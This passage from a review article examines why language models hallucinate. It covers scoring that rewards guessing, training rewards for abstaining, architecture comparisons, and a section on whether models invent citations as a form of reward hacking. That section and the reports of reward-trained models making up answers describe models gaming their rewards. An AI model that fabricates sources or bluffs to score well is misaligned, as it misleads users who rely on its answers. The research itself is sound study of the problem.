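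The results fit the likelihood explanation and add a mechanism that the singleton theorem lacks. In the theorem, a model makes errors even when it predicts text as well as its data allow. The Elton John error is different because a model that had fully minimised its loss on accurate text would have taken the birthplace into account. Likelihood training pushes the model towards the correct answer, but only weakly. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, the training signal for an association is at most proportional to how often its words occur. If a type of prompt makes up one in a million training texts and the wrong association adds 2.5 to the loss each time, correcting it lowers the average loss by 0.0000025. The same correction for a phrase in one text out of a thousand lowers it a thousand times as much. A network with limited capacity and training time will therefore learn the common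 pattern long before the exception.

These results are evidence against the objective being the only cause of hallucination. The overconfidence about unfamiliar people came from a gap in the training text, and the two one-layer networks differed only in how their weights were arranged. Among these studies, only Kaplan and colleagues changed the loss to reduce hallucination, and the term they added preserves a model's old answers whether they are true or false.

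## Changing what the model is rewarded for

If likelihood training causes hallucination, training on a different objective should change how often models hallucinate. Developers already use a different objective in reinforcement learning, where they can choose a reward that is lower for a false answer than for no answer.

### Why guessing pays

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of beliefs about the answer, since at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. A model that guessed 10,000 unknown birthdays would get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, but it would still outscore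 one that always abstained.

A penalty of $L$ points for each wrong answer changes the calculation. Answering is now worthwhile only if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Instead of a penalty of $L$, a test can give $L/(1+L)$ points for abstaining, which sets the same threshold. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong weight limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

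Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for abstaining. In WildBench, a grading model scores answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer that may contain hallucinations, so a bluff can still score higher than an abstention. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a wrong answer below no answer, but neither earns credit when a benchmark measures accuracy.

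### A check that removes errors and lowers the score

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether this kind of scoring discourages developers from reducing hallucination. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, "I don't know" replaced the answer.

Each cell in this table gives the result without the check, then with it. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores.

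| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Score with an unstated penalty of 1 | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

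The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors, but a developer who ranked models by accuracy would reject it. When scoring deducts a point for each error, the check improves every model's score.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. For GPT-5 without the check, this raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18. With the check, it added only 0.02, so most of the benefit came from penalising errors rather than from announcing the penalty. They also report that a check helps under an open rubric with no penalty, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51, but this was a different check, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. The result shows that a model can use a second attempt in whichever way the scoring favours, but it isn't evidence that abstaining raises accuracy.

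Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a practical weakness. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a model that abstains well when given a confidence threshold may still guess in ordinary use.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

The SimpleQA test changed the scoring but left the models' weights alone. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed the reward during training. Their method samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer a reward $r_i$. It then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage, and lowers it for the others:

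$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, both get −1 and neither has an advantage, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either one. If the reward for abstaining is 0 instead, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question.

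Wei and colleagues compared several ways of training the same two starting models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The results are averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without access to documents. Responses not counted as right or wrong are abstentions.

| Training | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
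| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood, correct answers only | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Likelihood, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward of +1, 0 or −1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

This is the best direct test of the likelihood premise among these studies, because the starting model and the questions stay the same. Replacing likelihood with a reward doesn't by itself reduce hallucination. With a right-or-wrong reward, both models stopped abstaining and made more errors than before training. Errors fell sharply only when the reward distinguished abstaining from answering wrongly.

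Likelihood training also reduced errors when the training text contained abstentions, as in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. But reward training made the models better at choosing when to abstain. Llama abstained on nearly half the questions under both methods. Of the questions it answered, it got 63% wrong after likelihood training and 40% wrong after reward training.

The three-level reward mostly turned wrong answers into abstentions and added no knowledge. When the prompt included retrieved documents, the reward could both reduce errors and increase correct answers. On the CRAG question set, Llama's errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The documents also made the right-or-wrong reward less harmful. Averaged over the four question sets, that reward lowered Llama's error rate from 54.1% to 47.7%, though it raised Qwen's from 46.5% to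 50.1%.

Many of the remaining errors come from answers that the reward does not discourage. *TIAR* (2026) points out that rewards of +1, 0 and −1 set the threshold for answering at 50%, which is the rule above with $L = 1$. Under these rewards, a perfectly calibrated model should give answers it is 60% sure of, and 40% of those answers will be wrong.

*TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, from 1 when all the sampled attempts fail to −1 when they all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets this reward at $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of being right, and then adjusts it if the model abstains too often or too rarely. Before that adjustment, both schemes still give answering and abstaining the same expected reward when the model has a 50% chance of being right. They strengthen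 the incentive to answer above that point and to abstain below it, but a developer who wants fewer errors has to penalise errors more heavily.

### When training collapses into silence

A reward can also have the right optimum and still train a model to abstain on everything. Suppose a model answers every question and is right 30% of the time. An attempt earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average and an abstention earns 0, so abstaining more on every question raises the average reward before the model has learned which questions it can answer. *KARL* (2026) found that early in training, most of the groups affecting abstention contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. These groups pushed the model into what the paper calls an "abstention trap". Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

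*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the effect of rewarding abstention depends heavily on the model. On multiple-choice medical questions, a reward of 0.3 for abstaining cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model abstained on 41% of questions. The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B abstain on every question. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone failed because the models initially wrote "I don't know" so rarely that there were almost no abstentions to reward.

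*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and calls its results a "dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A scoring rule determines which behaviour receives the most reward, but training may get stuck before it reaches that behaviour.

### Rewards that increase invention

Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally rewards only correct solutions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects a model's responses to unanswerable questions. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a number the solution needs. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers and gives the average of the rest, but o3-mini removed the statement that the list starts at 1. A model rewarded only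 for correct solutions assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Ordinary reward training cut refusals on unanswerable questions by more than 80%, even though every question in the new data set came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 1% of the questions in each of three unanswerable sets. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, its refusal rates rose to 70–79%. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by a few percentage points. The change had little effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which still refused at most 4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems.

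This training teaches a model to recognise defective questions, which is different from recognising its own ignorance. Refusing an answerable problem still earned no reward, so guessing remained the best strategy for a model that couldn't solve it. Refusal rates also rose, to as high as 99%, on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. But the answerable test sets contained no questions about ordinary facts, so the experiment can't show whether the models also began refusing factual questions they could have answered.

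### What a right-or-wrong reward does to calibration

Likelihood training and reward training also have different effects on a model's probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the model gives them probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. The two objectives are then

$$\text{loss} = -(0.40\ln q_1 + 0.35\ln q_2 + 0.25\ln q_3), \qquad \text{reward} = 0.40\,q_1 + 0.35\,q_2 + 0.25\,q_3$$

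The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the evidence, but setting $q_1 = 1$ maximises the reward. A model that does this always gives the first answer, although that answer is right only 40% of the time. This is more accurate than sampling from the calibrated model, which would be right 34.5% of the time, but the probabilities no longer show how doubtful the answer is. In practice, reinforcement learning usually includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, which limits the effect.

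This is consistent with GPT-4 becoming less calibrated after reinforcement learning. In their paper on miscalibration, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that right-or-wrong rewards degrade calibration and that training on human preferences skews token probabilities. For example, GPT-4o may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. Hu and colleagues also describe a dilemma for developers. Teaching a model to abstain can make it withhold facts it knows, but training it only on correct answers forces it to guess.

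Penalising errors works less well when a model is poorly calibrated, because the model can follow a threshold of 75% only if it can identify which of its answers are that reliable. Without the consistency check, all four models in the SimpleQA study scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* favours a method from earlier work, in which the model states its confidence and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. The penalty for inaccurate confidence is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer is right 40% of the time, claiming certainty gives an average penalty of 0.60, while stating 40% gives 0.24, the lowest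 possible. The model can then give its best guess and still be honest about how likely it is to be right.

### Fake citations

Invented references are a useful test of the incentive account because the singleton argument gives little reason to expect them and readers can check whether a cited work exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether models invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.

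Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model. Naboulsi then tested 12 versions of open models on 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. The versions came from three model families, each with a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and two versions from later stages of post-training. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation.

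If models invent citations only because they can't recall the real ones, they should behave much the same on obscure works as on works that don't exist. The reward-hacking account predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most steeply for obscure works. For questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the last stage, but the rise was not significantly steeper than for well-known works.

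Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, and the rate then levelled off. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses a likelihood objective, so the timing counts against reinforcement learning as the main source of fake citations in these models. But the likelihood objective isn't clearly the cause either, because the base models had already trained on it. The training text did change, from general writing to examples of an assistant answering questions.

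Base models have a low rate of false citations partly because they rarely cite anything. Only 5% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained any citation, compared with 76% from the final version.

A second experiment changed only the prompt. Asking for at least two academic citations lowered the fabrication rate in base models from 9.0% to 0.8%. In post-trained models it raised the rate from 34.2% to 73.7%, or from 31.7% to 57.2% under the originally registered checking procedure. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. However, a base version of Qwen2.5-72B that Naboulsi added later fabricated more when asked for citations, so the fall in base models is less firmly established than the rise in post-trained models.

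Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about which works existed. The model scored post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A careless grader could therefore reward fabrication, but no experiment in the study changed the reward during training. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven", because a model that was only following the instruction to cite would produce the same results.

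*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) goes further and describes citation hallucination as induced by the request. Ten commercial models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for any. But a request for citations, like a question about a birthday, only gives a model an opportunity to invent something. It doesn't explain why the model supplies a false reference instead of saying that it has none.

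Some of these references end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to real publications. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase over the failure rate before chatbots became common. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. By August that year, these made up 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for the social sciences.

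These figures don't measure how often models invent references, because authors remove some of the fakes and write many references themselves. The increase could come from more people using models, even if the models were improving. When the names in a fake reference matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more than the researchers named in comparable real references. We would expect this if models fill gaps with names that are common in their training text.

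### Released models

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly, although they are about equally accurate. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published a comparison on SimpleQA in which o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%. GPT-5-mini, in its reasoning version, was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, and abstained on the rest. The later *Nature* study repeated the test with and without an instruction to guess:

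| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

One sentence in the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's error rate by 56 percentage points and removed nearly all of the difference between the two models. GPT-5-mini gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only about six more correct ones, so it had mostly been abstaining where it would have been wrong. The two models have similar knowledge and differ mainly in when they answer.

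Most headline scores don't show this difference, so *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't right, including abstentions.

On the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy at 79% and the highest net score at 67. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of questions, and its hallucination rate is about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. They are wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, so they give at most a third as many false answers as Fable 5.2.

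The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, not how often it lacks the right answer. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes next after Gemini 4, with 8%. On the older version of the test, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a rate of 1% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September 2026. A model can get a rate this low by declining to answer almost every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model can even find it easier to know its limits, since a model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little must judge how far to trust its answer.

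Newer models don't always abstain more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less than its predecessor when answering factual questions without access to documents. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same. Anthropic reported that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Developers' figures also depend on how they run the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who complain that the system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always explain its evaluations properly.

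These models presumably all began with next-token prediction, yet their hallucination rates range from a few per cent to well over half, so the pretraining objective alone doesn't determine a released model's rate. The comparison can't identify what causes the variation, because the models also differ in size, training text, post-training and the amount of reasoning before each answer. The objective may still contribute, since likelihood training could give every base model the same tendency to hallucinate, which developers then suppress to different degrees. The experiments by Wei and colleagues and the change of instruction for GPT-5-mini are better evidence, because each keeps the starting weights the same.

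### Whether incentives only preserve hallucination

One objection to the incentive account is that it explains why hallucination persists but not why it begins, since base models produce falsehoods before anyone rewards them for guessing. Kalai and colleagues accept that the two need separate explanations. In Naboulsi's study, the base models fabricated citations in 9% of answers to plain questions, which is consistent with this view.

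The objection is only partly right, because rewards can also create new falsehoods. Both models that Wei and colleagues trained with a right-or-wrong reward made more errors than before when they had no documents, because they made up answers where they had previously abstained. The models in the study by Shi and colleagues likewise began to make up answers to impossible questions they would previously have refused.

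The weakest step in the account is the one from public tests to training. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and methods by looking at benchmark scores. This is plausible, but no experiment has changed the leaderboards and observed what developers did. *AA-Omniscience* has penalised wrong answers since November 2025. In Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results, the best net score on the original version was 33. By September it had risen to 44, but the best accuracy had also risen, from 57% to 67%, so better knowledge could account for the whole improvement.

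Every reward-trained model that still answered questions made some errors. These errors are consistent with Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that the architecture causes hallucination whatever the incentive, but they are weak evidence for it, because a model can maximise a reward with a 50% threshold and still make errors.

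## Comparisons of transformers with other architectures

Ackermann and Emanuilov make the fullest argument that the transformer itself causes hallucination. Their premises are that a transformer models relations among tokens and not the world, that it must always produce a continuation, and that it has no internal way to abstain.

### The structural argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov point out that "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" get similar vectors because they occur together in text. In their view, this gives a model associations but no contact with the things the words name. In their main example, a user tells a model that Aristotle learned from Galileo about the motion of the heavens, and asks how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy. Galileo was born nearly 1,900 years after Aristotle died, but the model may still explain the influence fluently because the names and the subject fit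 together. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, and that models that do make it can often give the right dates when asked directly.

A model that can give both dates has learned the facts that rule out the story but failed to use them, as in the Elton John example. The first premise also isn't specific to transformers. A recurrent network trained on the same text has just as little contact with the world, so if that lack of contact causes hallucination, replacing attention won't help.

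The second premise is true only in a narrow sense. A transformer always assigns probabilities to a next token, but it doesn't have to assert anything, because that token can be the end marker or the first word of "I don't know".

Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this reply. They regard "I don't know" as one more learned phrase, which a model produces in contexts that resemble those where it learned the phrase. They may be right, but in practice what matters is whether the model says it in response to the right questions. GPT-5-mini mostly did, though far from perfectly. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess on questions it had declined to answer, about 9% of its guesses were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction.

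Other results also count against the third premise. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction alone brought the hallucination rate of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to zero, though it also led to needless abstention on 10% of answerable questions. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to verify their own answers. The training used a single set of trivia questions, yet hallucination also fell on other sets, which would be unexpected if the models had only learned which wordings call for "I don't know". *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines how the choice between answering and abstaining arises inside ten transformer models.

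### The Licensing Oracle

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) tested an external check on questions about rivers in the United States. A language model writes an answer using relevant material retrieved from a database of 118,047 statements, such as a river's length or the states it crosses. Another program extracts the factual claims from the answer, and the Oracle looks up each one. If a claim isn't in the database, or breaks a rule such as "a river's source is higher than its mouth", the user gets "I don't know" instead of the answer.

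| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on the answers | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini with retrieved documents | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Database retrieval with the Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

The paper reports no false answers and no inappropriate abstentions with the Oracle in place. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, accuracy was 89.0%, again with no false answers.

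These perfect scores follow largely from the design. The scoring treats the database as the truth, and the Oracle passes only claims found in the database, so almost no answer can be scored as false. A trigram model, or a person typing guesses, would score equally well on this measure. Retrieval accounts for the gain in accuracy, since Gemini reached 89.5% without the Oracle.

Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that they ran each condition once, assumed that the program extracts claims perfectly, and used a language model to fill in about 15% of the database's attributes, so an invented river length could count as true. The Oracle also rejected only half of the claims that broke a rule, which is hard to reconcile with a deterministic guarantee.

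They treat the failure of fine-tuning as evidence that training can't teach a model to abstain. But Gemma scored 8.5% on what appear to be the questions it was trained on, while they estimate that guessing would score 20%. That suggests a fault in the training or the scoring. They call the other fine-tuned version's abstentions barely better than chance because 56.7% were appropriate. But random abstention would score 50% only if abstaining was appropriate for half the questions, and they don't report that share. This version was also trained on examples containing "I don't know", rather than with a penalty for wrong answers, which is the kind of incentive Kalai and colleagues propose.

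The experiment shows that an external check helps where a good database exists. It doesn't test the architecture, because every model that wrote answers was a transformer, as is the program that extracts the claims.

### Recurrent and hybrid models

A transformer can attend to every earlier token, while a recurrent model has only a running summary of the text. Hybrid models mix layers of both kinds. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared all three on 20 hallucination tasks, using models from under one billion to 70 billion parameters. Some tasks measured factuality, such as answering questions from memory, and others faithfulness to the prompt, such as summarising an article.

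Neither transformers nor their rivals hallucinated more overall, but they differed on particular tasks. One set of questions, PopQA, asks about obscure facts. Another, MemoTrap, asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, so a model that recites the usual one fails. Higher scores are better:

| Transformer and its rival | PopQA, transformer | PopQA, rival | MemoTrap, transformer | MemoTrap, rival |
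|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B and FalconMamba 7B | 17.5 | 0.7 | 38.9 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B and RecurrentGemma 2B | 13.6 | 7.6 | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B and RecurrentGemma 9B | 18.2 | 16.0 | 34.4 | 43.4 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models store less rare knowledge and rely more on the prompt, which would make transformers better on factual hallucination and worse on contextual hallucination. The claim about rare knowledge is doubtful. FalconMamba averaged 39.9 on the closed-book questions, which include PopQA, while Falcon averaged 33.0. A model that does so well on the other questions probably hasn't lost nearly all its rare knowledge. PopQA counts only exact matches, so FalconMamba's score of 0.7 on it may partly reflect how the model phrases its answers.

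The paired models also differ in their training. To control for this, Huang and colleagues took Llama 3 8B and replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with layers from Mamba, a recurrent design. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to random values. They then trained the new layers of both versions on the same text and gave both the same instruction tuning. The scores after tuning follow from the changes they report:

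| Change to Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness before tuning | After tuning | Factuality before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of attention layers reset | 31.4 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| 25% replaced with Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| 50% of attention layers reset | 30.3 | 34.8 | 39.0 | 40.6 |
| 50% replaced with Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.6 |

Before tuning, the Mamba layers made the model about four points more faithful. Tuning then raised the faithfulness of the all-attention versions by about the same amount, so the gap almost disappeared. Factuality never differed by more than 1.6 points. The choice of layer therefore made little lasting difference in the best-controlled part of the study, although every version kept at least half of the attention layers.

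### A planted falsehood

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared complete models from two families, the Pythia transformers and the Mamba models, which don't use attention. The families come in similar sizes, and their developers trained them on the same tokens from the same collection of text. The largest model of each family answered three of 200 obscure questions correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. The model without attention recalled as few facts and guessed as readily as the transformer, though with scores this low the test couldn't have detected a small difference.

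The two families behaved differently when the prompt contained a falsehood. Sadi and colleagues planted statements such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney" among true ones and then asked about them. These are the shares of answers that repeated the falsehood from a 31-line text:

| Size of Pythia and Mamba | Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million and 370 million | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 1 billion and 790 million | 97.3% | 70.9% |
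| 1.4 billion each | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8 billion each | 95.5% | 76.3% |

The gap persisted on facts that both models in a pair had learned. The larger Mamba models had not simply missed the line either, since Mamba 2.8B gave the right answer in seven cases out of eight when the text stated a true fact it hadn't learned. But the rates varied irregularly with model size, from 29.4% at one size to 76.3% at the next, which suggests that something besides the architecture affects them.

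Whether this favours Mamba depends on the definition of hallucination. Pythia repeated the prompt's statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is a hallucination if answers are judged against real-world facts. However, the worked examples in the prompt indicate that answers should be based only on the text, and by that standard Mamba hallucinated when it answered Canberra.

The result also seems to contradict the proverb test, where recurrent models followed the prompt more than transformers did. Length may partly explain this, because Mamba 2.8B repeated 93.7% of the falsehoods in nine-line texts. Huang and colleagues also didn't find their pattern in Pythia and Mamba, which they attribute to those models being trained on less text. Neither study is enough to conclude that attention in general makes models rely on the prompt more or less.

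### Finding facts in the prompt

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports the most careful comparison of architectures. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens. The study compared transformers with three linear models, which are recurrent designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory. At 8 billion parameters, the transformers averaged 66.9 and 67.7 on 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, and the linear models averaged between 67.2 and 68.2. This is further evidence against the idea that models without attention store fewer facts.

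Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years through unrelated Wikipedia text in a prompt and asked models for one of the years. Without the unrelated text, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 2,000 tokens of it, both 8-billion-parameter transformers still scored above 97%, but the best linear model of that size scored 68.2%. With 4,000 tokens, the better transformer scored 94.6% and the best linear model 50.2%.

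Replacing attention greatly increased errors here, whereas it should have reduced them if the transformer were to blame for hallucination. Not all of the errors were necessarily inventions, since the test checks only whether the right year appears. A small change within the transformer also had a large effect. At 1.3 billion parameters and with 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the ordinary version scored 39.8%, while a version with extra connections between neighbouring tokens and a modified position encoding scored 93.1%.

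Allen-Zhu doubts that the linear models have too little memory to store five names and dates. They have to learn to store such facts before the question appears, and seem to learn this slowly. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that two changes to training, used together, gave four linear designs a lower loss than an ordinarily trained transformer on tokens that depend on recalling something at least 512 tokens back. Their loss remained higher at shorter distances. Adding a few attention layers can also close much of the gap, according to earlier work cited in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026). In such hybrids, the linear layers construct the query that the attention layers use to search the text.

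### Diffusion language models

Left-to-right generation is another suspected cause of hallucination, and diffusion language models don't use it. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the rest. To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in an order that can depend on its confidence at each position.

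*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters. Its training still raises likelihood, though indirectly. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) gives the objective for a text $y$ that follows a prompt $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,y_t^i \text{ hidden}} \log p_\theta(y^i \mid y_t, x)\right] \;\le\; \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

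Here $t$ is the probability of hiding each token, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $y_t$ is the text with those tokens hidden. The right-hand side is the log-probability of the whole text under the model, so training raises a lower bound on likelihood.

A text of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, shows where the bound comes from. Working out the average over $t$ gives

$$\tfrac12 \log\bigl[p(a)\,p(b \mid a)\bigr] + \tfrac12 \log\bigl[p(b)\,p(a \mid b)\bigr]$$

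This objective is the average log-probability of writing the text in each of the two possible orders. If the model gives the text a probability of 0.002 in one order and 0.0005 in the other, and the order is random, the true probability is the mean, 0.00125. The objective corresponds to a probability of only 0.001, so it is a lower bound. The two values are equal when the order makes no difference. The bound is tight in practice, but it doesn't measure whether the text is true.

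LLaDA also uses a transformer to predict the masked tokens, as *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) notes. Comparing it with an autoregressive transformer therefore tests the combined effects of generation order and bidirectional attention, but not the effects of the transformer architecture or likelihood training.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) paired the diffusion model LLaDA with Llama 3, which has a similar design. It paired another diffusion model, Dream, with Qwen2.5, whose weights were used to initialise Dream. All four were base models.

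| Result | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Claims in long answers that the source supports | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented medicines and species treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on every line. For LLaDA, this may be largely because it had less training data, 2.3 trillion tokens according to *LLaDA 1.5* (2025), compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3. Dream is the better comparison and shows a smaller gap, but the extra training that turned Qwen into a diffusion model may also have damaged some of its knowledge.

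Guo and Tan note that these models can't change a token once they have filled it in. An early mistake therefore stays and shapes the rest of the text, much as in snowballing, though it may be in the middle of the answer. Many of the failures they describe are unlike ordinary hallucination. A model may place a stray number or piece of code late in the text, then fill in the words before it to lead up to it, producing a mathematics lesson that the user didn't request.

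Results were mixed among instruction-tuned models. LLaDA2.0-mini treated 39% of invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the ordinary model it was built from. This could be a real advantage, but nearly half of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals contained the same stock phrase, so it may just have learned to refuse more often. Dream's tuned version also accepted fewer invented names than Qwen's, partly because Dream declined to discuss medicines at all.

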